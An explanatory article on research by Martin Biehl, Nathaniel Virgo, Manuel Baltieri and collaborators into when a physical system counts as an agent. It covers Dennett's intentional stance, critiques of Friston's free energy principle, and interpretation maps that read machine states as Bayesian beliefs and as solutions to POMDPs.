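# When a physical system counts as an agent: research at Araya and by its collaborators on agency, active inference and the free energy principle

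## What question does this research ask, and who works on it?

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. People, dogs and bacteria are the usual examples, and engineers also use the word for robots and computer programs. Physics has no such category, so a complete physical description of a dog would give the positions and motions of its particles and the laws they obey without mentioning beliefs or goals. A small network of researchers, several of whom have worked at the Tokyo company Araya, is trying to find mathematical conditions under which we can say that a physical system believes or wants something.

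Martin Biehl, who has worked on the problem longest within this network, described it in a doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017). Biehl assumes that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and determine everything that happens, with or without an element of chance. An agent makes things happen, but if the laws already determine what happens, it is hard to see what is left for the agent to do. Yet a region of space with a human in it plainly differs from an empty one, and a theory of agents should explain the difference without adding new physics.

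This research asks what physical fact separates an agent, such as an animal, from an object such as a rolling ball, and on which side a thermostat falls. Gravity and the shape of the slope fully explain why a ball rolls to the bottom of a hill, so saying that it wants to be there adds nothing. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. "It thinks the room is too cold" is a handy summary of its state, although there may be nothing inside but a strip of metal that bends with the temperature. Hardly anyone doubts that a hungry animal wants food, but its nerves and muscles obey the same physical laws as the ball. Complexity alone cannot be what makes the difference, since a hurricane is very complex. In a slide from a talk on agency, *The free energy principle and the internal model principle* (Baltieri, 2023) places the rolling ball on one chart with hurricanes,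 plants, the governor of a steam engine, ChatGPT and an octopus.

### The intentional stance

The network starts from a distinction the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew in *True Believers* (1981) between three ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance ignores those details, as when someone predicts when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. For Dennett, a system is a believer in the full sense if this method yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and nothing more is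 required.

The method works on people and most mammals. Dennett also applied it to thermostats and to clams, which he described as staying shut until they are convinced that danger has passed. The worry is that it can be applied to anything. In Dennett's own example, we could explain why a lectern doesn't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replied that the method doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do, because we already knew that and chose its beliefs to fit. Much the same is true of the ball.

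The thermostat is a harder case. An engineer who understands it doesn't need the intentional stance, and Dennett, developing an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, imagined Martians who understand us equally well and can predict Wall Street particle by particle. He did not think this meant that human beliefs exist only for observers who are too slow to do the physics. In his view, we can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Martians who followed every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a similar argument about animals. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers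 exactly those cases, but "it wants food" does. A simple thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so the mechanism already explains all the cases together, and saying that the thermostat wants something does not unify them any further.

Dennett noticed another problem with saying that a thermostat has beliefs. The same control mechanism, attached to different inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it makes its state a belief about temperature. Dennett expected the range of possible interpretations to shrink as a system gained more senses and more ways of acting, until only one was practically possible. In the mathematics that Biehl and others went on to develop, however, one system usually still admits many interpretations.

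That mathematics also changes Dennett's test, which asks whether describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour better than physics does. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) suppose that the observer already knows how the system works physically, which they admit is a strong assumption. They then ask whether beliefs and goals can be assigned consistently to its physical states. The assigned beliefs must change as a rational agent's would, and the system's outputs must be the best actions given those beliefs and goals. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent seeks reward while seeing only part of the world's state.) This question has a definite answer that doesn't depend on how clever or fast the observer is. But consistency is easy to achieve, since even a lectern can be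 assigned a single belief that never changes, so the test needs some further way to tell trivial interpretations from interesting ones.

### Finding a candidate and interpreting it

Before applying any such test, researchers must separate the candidate agent from its surroundings, and Biehl's early research was about how to do this. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (2016), Biehl, Ikegami and Polani pointed out that a bacterium can't be identified with a fixed set of particles or a fixed region of space, because it exchanges its matter, moves, and might have been somewhere else had history begun a little differently. They proposed to look instead for patterns that extend over space and time and whose parts are statistically dependent on each other. However such a pattern is divided, the whole is more probable than it would be if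 the pieces were independent. In the thesis, Biehl developed this into a full theory of such entities, with definitions of their actions and perceptions. He conceded that soap bubbles qualify as entities without being agents, and left the definition of goals for later.

Most of the later work instead takes the boundary as given, usually by starting with a machine that has inputs, internal states and sometimes outputs. The question is then whether an observer can interpret that machine as an agent. This simplification makes exact theorems possible, but a positive answer doesn't explain why the observer drew the boundary there. The free energy principle is more ambitious because it is meant to find the boundary and the beliefs together.

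### Beliefs as probabilities

In this literature a belief is an assignment of probabilities to possible states of the world, and Bayes' rule states how those probabilities should change when new evidence arrives. Take Dennett's clam, with invented numbers. The clam gives a probability of 0.2 to there being a predator nearby and 0.8 to there being none. Then a shadow passes. Suppose that a shadow has a 90% chance of passing when a predator is near and a 30% chance when none is. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the evidence in that case:

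- predator: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- no predator: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

The two products add up to 0.42, the overall probability of a shadow. Dividing 0.18 by this total raises the probability of a predator to about 0.43. A second shadow would raise it to about 0.69, if it is independent of the first and the situation has not changed. Statisticians call the starting belief the prior and the updated one the posterior.

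The clam doesn't need to do any arithmetic. Suppose the tension in one of its muscles rises a step with each shadow. If an observer can interpret the first level of tension as 0.2, the next as 0.43 and the third as 0.69, then the muscle changes just as a belief should. The network's own theory developed from the precise question of whether such an assignment exists for a given system.

### The free energy principle and active inference

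The best-known attempt to derive beliefs from physics is the free energy principle (FEP) of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) considered systems that change under fixed laws plus random noise and that are ergodic, meaning roughly that over a long enough time they visit their possible states in fixed proportions. Friston argued that if such a system has a Markov blanket, its internal states will appear to infer what is happening outside and to act to preserve the system.

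A Markov blanket is the set of variables that lies between a system and its surroundings. Once we know those variables, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) describes this as the boundary of a system, such as a cell, in a statistical sense; it is a fact about probabilities and need not coincide with a physical wall. The blanket has a sensory part and an active part. For a thermostat these might be the thermometer reading and the position of the heating switch. They form a blanket if, for someone who knows both, inspecting the electronics would reveal nothing more about the air in the room. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, write one version of the condition as

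p(ψ, s, a, λ) = p(ψ | s, a) · p(λ | s, a) · p(s, a)

where ψ stands for the external variables, s for the sensory ones, a for the active ones and λ for the internal ones. The bar means "given".

Each state of the blanket has an average internal state and a probability distribution over what may be going on outside. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) pairs the two, so that the internal state can stand for the distribution as a belief, much as muscle tension stood for a probability in the clam. Friston also claims that the internal and active states will appear to reduce variational free energy. This is the surprise of an observation (minus the natural logarithm of its probability) plus the KL divergence between the current belief and the correct posterior. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when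 they are equal, so free energy can never be smaller than surprise. For the clam, the surprise of the first shadow is −ln 0.42, or about 0.87. If the clam still gives a predator a probability of 0.2 after the shadow, the free energy is about 0.98. It falls to its minimum of 0.87 when the belief reaches 0.43, the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

If this derivation worked in general, it would be remarkable, because a system's beliefs would follow from its statistics and researchers wouldn't have to assume them. The 2020 version of the claim covers any "thing" that settles into a steady state away from equilibrium. That could include many systems that nobody would call agents, so researchers would still have to explain what distinguishes an animal from a thermostat. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai also found that important steps of the argument fail without further assumptions.

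Active inference uses much of the same mathematics as the FEP, but the modeller begins with an agent, gives it a probabilistic model of its world, and has it choose actions by minimising a related quantity, expected free energy. Baltieri says that researchers working in the style of the FEP try to define agency, while those working in the style of active inference assume it. Baltieri adds that the cost function of active inference would ideally follow from the FEP, but can be used without being derived from it. *The Markov blankets of life* presents active inference as a corollary of the FEP, and some authors use the two terms interchangeably.

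This distinction determines which work a criticism applies to. Biehl and colleagues state that the faults they found do not affect approaches that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the outset. Conversely, a robot's good performance under active inference is not evidence that physical systems in general hold beliefs, because the robot's designer supplied its beliefs.

### The researchers and their funding

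This research comes from a network of collaborators rather than a single Araya project. Biehl did a doctorate under Daniel Polani at the University of Hertfordshire and spent two long research stays in Tokyo, one at the invitation of Takashi Ikegami and the other at the invitation of Nathaniel Virgo of the Earth-Life Science Institute. By early 2021 Biehl was at Araya, and wrote the critique of the FEP there with Ryota Kanai, also of Araya, and Felix Pollock of Monash University in Australia. In the same year, *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) presented the network's own approach, defining what it means to read a system's states as beliefs. Simon McGregor, of the University of Sussex, had earlier begun a programme on "as-if" agency, which aims to express Dennett's stance mathematically.

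By 2022, Biehl had moved to Cross Labs, part of the Tokyo company Cross Compass. Manuel Baltieri joined Araya in November 2021, some months after the critique came out, and became a chief researcher there in October 2022, according to Baltieri's *Academic CV*. Baltieri had previously worked on the FEP and active inference. A profile on the funding site Manifund sets out the hypothesis Baltieri now pursues, that an autonomous system counts as an agent only if it models the relevant parts of its environment.

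Baltieri, Biehl and Virgo wrote two papers with Matteo Capucci in 2025. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects the network's notion of belief with an older idea from control theory. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about systems that achieve a goal. The papers still list Baltieri at Araya and Biehl at Cross Labs, and they list Virgo at both the University of Hertfordshire and the Earth-Life Science Institute. Capucci is listed as an independent researcher, with the University of Strathclyde as a second affiliation in the control theory paper.

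The John Templeton Foundation, an American charity, supported this research through a grant for "Bayesian agents in a physical world". According to the foundation's project description, observers have some choice in what they treat as an agent, and the project aims to map how a system's physical properties limit that choice. Virgo and Biehl have received Templeton money, and the AI company GoodAI helped fund their 2022 paper. Japan's Moonshot research programme supports Baltieri, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds Capucci.

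## Does the free energy principle show that physical systems hold beliefs?

Friston's 2013 argument for the free energy principle does not show that physical systems hold beliefs. It starts from a system's steady state and boundary and concludes that the system's interior holds correct beliefs about its surroundings. Biehl and colleagues split the argument into six steps and built small systems in which several of the steps fail. Friston and two co-authors replied by narrowing the principle and changing what holds the belief. The narrower version avoids most of the counterexamples but makes a weaker claim about the interior.

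### From noise to beliefs

Friston starts with a system whose state x changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + noise

where f gives the direction and speed in which the system tends to move from each state. A probability density p*(x) describes the steady state. Friston sorts the variables into external (ψ), sensory (s), active (a) and internal (λ), and restricts their influence on each other. External and sensory variables respond to ψ, s and a, but not directly to λ. Active and internal variables respond to s, a and λ, but not directly to ψ.

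The next step rewrites the motion in terms of the steady state:

f(x) = (Γ + R) · ∇ ln p*(x)

The gradient ∇ ln p* points towards more probable states. Γ is the strength of the noise, and its term pulls the system back towards those states as the noise scatters it. R makes the system circulate among equally probable states, like a marble circling inside a bowl at constant height. For example, a single variable with dx/dt = −x + noise and Γ = 1 has a bell-curve steady state proportional to exp(−x²/2). The gradient of its logarithm is −x, which equals f. The equation doesn't involve belief yet. It only describes how a system with a steady state drifts back towards the states it usually occupies.

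Friston then simplifies the equation so that the internal variables follow only the gradient with respect to λ, and the active variables only the gradient with respect to a. To bring in beliefs, Friston introduces q(ψ|λ), a probability density over the external variables that depends on the internal state alone, and defines the free energy as

F = −ln p*(s, a, λ) + KL[ q(ψ|λ) ‖ p*(ψ|s, a, λ) ]

The first term is surprise, and the second is a KL divergence that compares the candidate belief q with the correct posterior. According to Friston's "free energy lemma", internal and active variables move so as to reduce F. But by the previous step, they move so as to reduce surprise alone. Both descriptions can be right only if the KL term does not affect the motion, which means, except in special cases, that its gradient is zero. Friston inferred that the divergence itself is zero, so that q equals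 the posterior and the internal states "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

### Two definitions of a blanket

The 2013 paper defined a Markov blanket by influence, using the restrictions on f just described. Later papers used conditional independence at steady state. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other. Their first counterexample has one variable of each type:

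- dψ/dt = −ψ − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise
- ds/dt = −⅔ψ − s − ⅔a + noise
- da/dt = −⅔s − a − ⅔λ + noise
- dλ/dt = −⅔s − ⅔a − λ + noise

The internal variable λ and the external variable ψ do not appear in each other's equations, so neither directly influences the other. In a linear system like this one, they are independent given the blanket, s and a, only if their entry in the inverse of the covariance matrix is zero. Here that entry is −12/85, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between ψ and λ even when s and a are known. The correlation arises because s and a have influenced both ψ and λ over time, and their past values cannot be fully recovered from their present ones.

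Conversely, a statistical blanket does not prove that the inside and outside have no direct influence on each other. In a second example, they do influence each other directly, with a coefficient of about −0.08, but the numbers balance so that the two are independent given the blanket.

Some later versions of the theory add an assumption about R that rules out circulation between certain groups of variables. One such assumption, combined with the restrictions on influence, leaves the variables in a chain, in the order external, sensory, active, internal. The sensory variables can then influence the internal ones only through the active ones, and Biehl and colleagues questioned whether they should still be called "sensory".

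### A belief that never changes

Even if a system satisfies both definitions, there may be no suitable q. In another of the critique's examples, the external variable follows dψ/dt = −ψ + a/2 + noise, while s, a and λ each drift back towards zero without responding to any other variable. Given a, the average value of ψ is a/4, so a correct belief about ψ has to change whenever a does. But q can depend only on λ, which in this system carries no information about a. The KL term therefore changes with a whatever q we choose, and the lemma fails.

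The internal variable in this example is cut off from everything else, which makes the example look contrived. But Biehl and colleagues also derived a general restriction. In linear systems that obey Friston's simplified equations, the lemma can hold only if the active variables carry no information about the outside beyond what the other variables already provide. They found similar contradictions when they used more general equations.

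Where a suitable q does exist, it can be badly wrong. Consider a chain in which each variable influences only its neighbours, with a coefficient of ½. The correct posterior for ψ is then a bell curve with mean s/2 and variance 1. Now let q be a bell curve with a fixed mean m and variance 1, whatever the internal state. The divergence is

KL = ½(m − s/2)²

This does not depend on a or λ, so its gradient with respect to both is zero and the lemma holds. Yet with m = 0 the divergence is 0.5 when s = 2 and 12.5 when s = 10, and it has no upper limit. The "belief" is a constant that does not change with the evidence, much like the one Dennett jokingly attributed to the lectern. A zero gradient means only that the divergence does not change with a or λ, so Friston's conclusion that the divergence is zero does not follow.

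### The reply

Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that, of the critique's observations, "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They accept that restricted influence and conditional independence are different conditions. In their view, the principle covers only systems that satisfy both, and the blanket arises from sparse coupling, in which no variable responds to all the others. They admit that early papers did not make this explicit. They also give a form of the equations that guarantees a blanket by excluding circulation that links internal or active variables with external or sensory ones.

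This rules out the examples in which one condition holds without the other, and the example with the isolated internal variable. It is also a substantial concession, because the reply now assumes the restriction that Biehl and colleagues derived, that active variables add no information about the outside. The chain with the constant belief has no circulation, so it satisfies the narrower conditions and needs a separate answer.

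Friston and colleagues answer that the divergence needs no upper bound. Adding a constant to a quantity leaves its gradient unchanged, so a system moves in the same way whether the gap between belief and posterior is small or enormous, provided that the gap stays roughly the same. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a constant gap, and they distinguish two readings. On the first, the belief equals the posterior by stipulation, but then we do not know how the internal states encode it. On the second, we choose a form for the belief, such as a bell curve, and the inference is only approximate. Their argument about constants is correct about motion, but if a system would move identically with an accurate belief and with an absurd one, we cannot tell from its motion which it has.

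In the 2013 argument, as Biehl and colleagues read it, the internal state at a given moment carries the belief. The reply also changes this, by assigning the belief to the expected internal state, which is the average of λ over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state. Friston and colleagues compare this with the way neuroscientists average many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus. In their example of a mercury thermometer, the air temperature is external, the temperature of the mercury is sensory, its volume is active and the height of the column is internal. The expected height, given the state of the blanket, then stands for a belief about the air temperature.

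Biehl and colleagues had already commented on this version, which appeared in papers from 2019 onwards. They called it a different proposal and said their technical counterexamples do not apply to it, but they objected to its interpretation. The expected or most likely internal state is a function of the blanket state. Someone who knows the mercury's temperature and volume can work out the expected height without looking at the column, and the actual height adds nothing to a prediction of the air temperature. Since the blanket alone determines the belief, it is unclear why we should say that the interior holds it.

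The pairing can also fail, as it does in the four-variable chain, where the expected internal state is a/2 and the expected external state is s/2. Two blanket states with the same a but different s give the same expected internal state but different expected external states, so the expected internal state cannot encode the right belief for both. The theory therefore needs the further assumption that the expected internal state determines the expected external state.

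### How many systems qualify?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the newer version's assumptions on linear systems whose variables influence each other weakly. The assumption that expected internal and external states determine each other holds in many linear systems, with or without a Markov blanket, provided that the inside and the outside each have at least as many variables as the blanket.

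The other requirements held only in special cases. If we keep only the largest effects of these weak influences, restricted influence produces a blanket. Once we include the smaller, second-order effects, inside and outside become linked, because the same blanket variables drive both. This link vanishes only in special arrangements or when the coefficients happen to cancel. Removing the unwanted circulation is harder still, since it requires each group of variables to influence its neighbours exactly as strongly as they influence it. Aguilera and colleagues argue that living things lack this symmetry, because asymmetric exchanges with the environment help keep a cell's interior different from its exterior.

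They raised a further problem that would remain even if every system had a perfect blanket. The theory shows that an average flow points towards lower free energy. This flow is the system's rate of change, averaged over all the histories that could have led to a given blanket state. A real system has only one history, and what it does next depends on that history. In their two-variable example, the system spirals in towards a resting point, while the average flow points away from that point. In their simulations, a variable that followed the average flow soon drifted away from the true expected state, even with very little noise. They compare the theory to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which could be true and still be of little use in predicting what any one animal will do.

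Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, responded to the first part of this. They agree that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket, and they derive exact conditions for when it does in systems with a bell-shaped steady state. They point out that whether systems that meet these conditions are rare depends on which systems we expect to encounter. If each variable interacts only with a few close neighbours, the matrices that describe a large system consist mostly of zeros, and the products that would spoil the blanket vanish with high probability. They leave it to future work to check whether realistic models have this property. Their argument does not address the problem of average flows.

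*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) draws the bolder conclusion that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in sufficiently large ones, so that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets". If so, the criticism that the theory applies to almost nothing is wrong. But the theory also becomes less useful for deciding which systems are agents, since rocks and lecterns are large physical systems too.

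### How its defenders present the principle now

One way to defend the principle is to treat it as a modelling method. *On Bayesian Mechanics* applies it to "things", which it defines as having a Markov blanket and sparse coupling. The principle then works like an idealised model in physics, such as a frictionless plane. It cannot be false of a real animal, but it may fit the animal poorly, so researchers have to check the fit in each case.

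A path-based formulation drops the assumption of a steady state, which is hard to defend for an organism that grows, ages and dies. It assigns probabilities to whole histories of a system instead of to its states at one moment. Under the new boundary condition, as Heins and Da Costa put it, sensory paths must not depend on internal paths, and active paths must not depend on external ones. The network's interpretation maps need no steady state either, because they test each change of state separately. The path-based version still attaches beliefs to the most likely internal path given what happens at the boundary, so the worry about where the belief resides remains.

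Philosophers have raised a related objection about what a Markov blanket is. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022), which Baltieri co-wrote, traces the idea to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced it as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. The paper adapts Pearl's example of a burglar alarm that reacts to movement. A burglar or a cat may cause the movement, and a power surge may also set off the alarm. The burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge form the Markov blanket of the movement, because once we know about all of them, a neighbour's phone call to report the alarm reveals nothing more about whether anything moved. This blanket is clearly part of a statistician's model, not a physical boundary, and a model with other variables would have a different blanket.

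The paper calls such tools "Pearl blankets", and reserves "Friston blankets" for supposed real boundaries between agents and their environments. A scientist who uses a Pearl blanket performs inference with a model. The claim that the bounded system itself performs inference requires further philosophical premises, which the mathematics does not supply. The paper drew 35 commentaries. *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), by the same four co-authors, examines what Friston blankets commit their users to and what they can explain, and criticises the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the FEP.

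### A steam engine that performs inference

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) had already examined how little it takes for a system to fit the equations of active inference. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* describes James Watt's governor, a device that regulates a steam engine, as an agent that performs inference. The governor has two metal balls on hinged arms, mounted on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. The philosopher Tim van Gelder had made the governor a standard example of a system that controls something without representing it.

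They treat the angle of the arms, θ, as the governor's observation. They then write down a generative model, meaning a set of assumptions about how observations arise. In this model θ is a noisy reading of a hidden state, and the hidden state returns to a target angle θ₀ at a rate α. Near equilibrium, and leaving out a constant, the free energy is

F ≈ ½[ π₁(θ − μ)² + π₂α²(μ − θ₀)² ]

where μ is the governor's estimate of the hidden state, and π₁ and π₂ express how reliable the observation and the model's assumption about the hidden state are. The estimate that minimises F is a weighted average of the observed angle and the target. Baltieri and colleagues assume that α is very large, so the target dominates. With invented numbers, let both reliabilities be 1, α be 10, the target 30° and the actual angle 40°. The estimate is then (40 + 100 × 30)/101, or about 30.1°. Perception barely reduces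 the error of almost 10°, so action has to do it. The equation for action makes the correction proportional to the deviation of the angle, just as the standard engineering equation does for an engine near its equilibrium speed.

So the governor can be described as performing active inference, and the description reproduces its known behaviour near equilibrium. Its "belief" that the angle is about 30° is false until the valve makes it true, so it works more like a goal. But Baltieri and colleagues chose the generative model, and no part of the governor stores it. They note that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment, and they conclude that such models are descriptions for an observer. If virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, that description explains little about how brains differ from other systems.

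*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts this about the governor but resists extending it to brains. An observer can regard the governor as being a model of its environment, whereas a brain may have a model that it uses to make predictions. The paper proposes that we should say a system has a model only if that hypothesis leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. The governor fails this test because engineers could already predict what it does. The test is close to Dennett's demand that the intentional stance be useful for prediction, and a derivation from steady states cannot replace it.

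None of this counts against active inference as a method for building agents or modelling behaviour, and researchers in the network continue to use it. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), which Baltieri and Kanai co-wrote, studies agents without direct knowledge of their own actions. But Aguilera and colleagues observe that theories of neurons, bacteria and plants as Bayesian reasoners get much of their authority from the FEP, even though they do not depend entirely on its mathematics. Those theories need evidence that is independent of the FEP.

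## When can a system's states be read as beliefs and its actions as pursuing a goal?

Friston tries to derive a system's beliefs from its physics. In the approach Virgo and colleagues took in 2021, an observer instead proposes what each internal state of a system means, and the system's dynamics determine whether the proposal is consistent. Other proposals may also be consistent, and the beliefs may be false.

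### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

The system here is a machine that moves from one internal state to another when it receives an input. The observer supplies a model and an interpretation map. The model lists the possible states of some hidden world and gives the probability of each input in each of those states. The interpretation map assigns to every internal state a probability distribution over the states of the hidden world, which counts as the machine's belief while it is in that internal state.

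Suppose the machine is in state m, receives input s and moves to state m′. The observer can now find the new belief in two ways, by applying Bayes' rule to the belief assigned to m or by looking up the belief assigned to m′. The consistency equation requires the two answers to agree. For a deterministic machine with finitely many states and a hidden world that does not change, it is

b(h | m′) = b(h | m) · p(s | h) / p(s | m)

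Here h is one possible state of the hidden world, and b(h | m) is the probability that the map assigns to h when the machine is in state m. The model supplies p(s | h), the probability of the input s if the hidden world is in state h. The denominator p(s | m) is the overall probability of the input, which is the sum of b(h | m) · p(s | h) over every h.

The equation must hold for every state and every input, except when the belief gives the input zero probability. Bayes' rule would then divide by zero, so the definition lets the machine move to any state. An observer can therefore interpret a change of state that doesn't otherwise fit by attributing to the machine certainty that the input would never come. Virgo and colleagues describe their rule as the weakest assumption available and list several stricter ones.

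One of their examples is a machine that stores a whole number, n, adding 1 when a coin lands heads and subtracting 1 when it lands tails. (Here n has infinitely many possible values, but the equation works in the same way.) The observer reads the machine as deciding whether the coin lands heads 3/4 or 1/4 of the time, starting from even odds at n = 0. A head is three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so each head multiplies the odds by 3 and each tail divides them by 3. In state n the odds are therefore 3ⁿ to 1, and the belief in the first hypothesis is 3ⁿ/(1 + 3ⁿ).

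At n = 2 the odds are 9 to 1 and the belief is 0.9. If the coin lands heads again, Bayes' rule works as follows:

- lands heads 3/4 of the time: 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675
- lands heads 1/4 of the time: 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

Dividing 0.675 by the total of 0.7 gives 27/28, or about 0.964. The machine has moved to n = 3, where the map assigns the same value. A tail would have lowered the belief to 0.75, the value the map assigns to n = 1. The machine's steps all agree with Bayes' rule in this way, although it only counts.

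### Many readings fit the same machine

A second observer might read the same machine as choosing between biases of 2/3 and 1/3. Each head then doubles the odds in favor of 2/3, and this reading is as consistent as the first.

| n | Belief, with biases 3/4 and 1/4 | Belief, with biases 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The starting odds are a choice too. If the observer assigns odds of 1 to 9 at n = 0, then n = 2 means even odds, and all the updates are still correct.

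The machine's dynamics rule out some readings. Suppose an observer proposes biases of 3/4 and 1/2, again with even odds at n = 0. A head raises the odds to 1.5, and a tail then halves them to 0.75. But the machine is back at n = 0, where the odds should be even, so the reading fails. For two hypotheses about a coin whose bias doesn't change, a reading works only if the two biases add up to 1, unless the observer interprets the machine as certain of one hypothesis from the start.

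A consistent belief can also be false. If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are wrong, but after 100 tosses n is still typically about 8 away from zero. On the first reading, the machine is then more than 99.9% sure of one of these false hypotheses. Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow this, because a system that reasons well in one environment may end up in another, and they want it to still count as a reasoner there.

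Observers can even interpret the same machine as having beliefs about different things. Another of their machines counts heads and tails separately, with both counts starting at 1. An observer can read it as estimating an unknown bias anywhere between 0 and 1. After three heads and one tail, the counts are 4 and 2, and the average estimate is 4/6, or about 0.67. But the difference between the counts is 2, so an observer can also apply the first machine's interpretation and say the machine is 90% sure that the coin lands heads 3/4 of the time.

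Further study of the machine's dynamics can't settle which reading is right, because each reading fits them exactly. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a wider context might help, for example if a designer intended one reading or evolution selected for it. They treat the remaining choice as part of what it means to take a stance. That is reasonable for defining a stance, but anyone who inspects a system to find out what it believes will be left with several candidates.

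The set always includes a trivial reading, in which every state carries the same belief, as with the lectern. For some machines, this is the only reading. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every input could take a discrete machine from any state to any other, all its states must carry the same belief, because a given input has only one correct posterior and every state the machine might land in has to carry it.

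The exact definition depends only on which changes of state are possible, not on how likely they are. So if a fault could move the coin counter from any number to any other, even once in a trillion tosses, the counter would lose every interesting interpretation, although it would behave almost exactly as before. Real physical systems are noisy, so the definition suits idealised machines much better than cells or nerves.

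### Adding goals and actions

A machine that only updates beliefs does not pursue a goal. Biehl and Virgo added goals using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, the hidden state changes partly in response to the agent's actions, and the agent receives only sensor values that depend on that state. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of hidden state and action. Solving the problem means choosing actions that maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The best action depends on the past only through the current belief about the hidden state.

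Biehl and Virgo start with a Moore machine, whose output depends only on its internal state. The observer chooses a POMDP and an interpretation map. The machine and the POMDP together count as an agent if two conditions hold:

- When an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the correct update of the old belief, taking into account how the machine's action may have changed the hidden state.
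- In every state, the machine's output is the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

Their example uses a POMDP that Edward Sondik analysed in 1978. The hidden variable has two possible values, and the machine's state m is a number between 0 and 1 that the observer reads as the probability of the first value. The machine outputs action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

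Suppose that m is 0.5, so the machine takes action 2. According to the model, the hidden variable will then have its first value with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. An input of 1 has a 90% chance of following the first value and a 40% chance of following the second, so Bayes' rule gives

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648

The machine's own rule for this case is m′ = 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), which also turns 0.5 into 0.648. If it instead received two inputs of 2 in a row, the machine would go from 0.5 to 0.12 and then to about 0.105, where its output switches to action 1.

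The updating condition therefore holds. For the optimality condition, Biehl and Virgo rely on Sondik's analysis, but the rewards they print do not fit the switching rule. Action 1 earns 4 when the hidden variable has its first value and −4 when it has its second, while action 2 earns 0 and −3. With these rewards, a machine that always took action 1 would average about −0.9 per step in the long run, while the machine in the example can average at most −1.5. The paper probably has a sign or a label reversed. But the definition does not depend on this example. Given any POMDP with a known optimal policy, we can build a machine whose states are the beliefs themselves and whose outputs follow that policy.

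The machine never observes the reward, which exists only in the observer's interpretation. The observer has so much freedom in choosing that interpretation that every deterministic Moore machine, such as a thermostat or a vending machine, qualifies as an agent. The observer can treat the hidden world as an imaginary twin of the machine that receives the same random inputs and always changes state in the same way. If the observer interprets the machine as certain of the twin's state, and assigns a reward of 1 whenever the machine gives the output that belongs to that state, then the beliefs update correctly and every output is optimal.

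However, the definition can exclude the interpretation a scientist would want. It requires both the belief updating and the choice of action to be exact, so a bee that forages well but makes occasional mistakes does not solve the foraging problem a biologist would write down. Biehl and Virgo say they assumed exactness for the sake of precision, not because it is realistic for living organisms. The observer must also know the system's full internal dynamics, which engineers often know for a computer program but nobody yet knows for a bee.

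### How this differs from the free energy principle

Both theories map a system's internal states to probability distributions over an outside world. Virgo and colleagues found a counterpart in the FEP literature for each part of their definition. The sensory variables act as inputs, and the system's steady state provides the model. The belief is a bell curve centred on the expected external state that corresponds to the internal state.

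In the FEP, the model comes from the real environment, which is why the theory needs a steady state. With an interpretation map, the observer chooses the model, so no steady state is needed and the model can differ from the real environment. This approach can therefore describe an animal that applies the habits of its old habitat to a new one. According to Biehl and Virgo, the original FEP cannot separate the model from the real environment, although a later proposal by Thomas Parr does so in a similar setting. An interpretation map also assigns the belief to the machine's actual state, which avoids the problem of the boundary alone fixing the belief.

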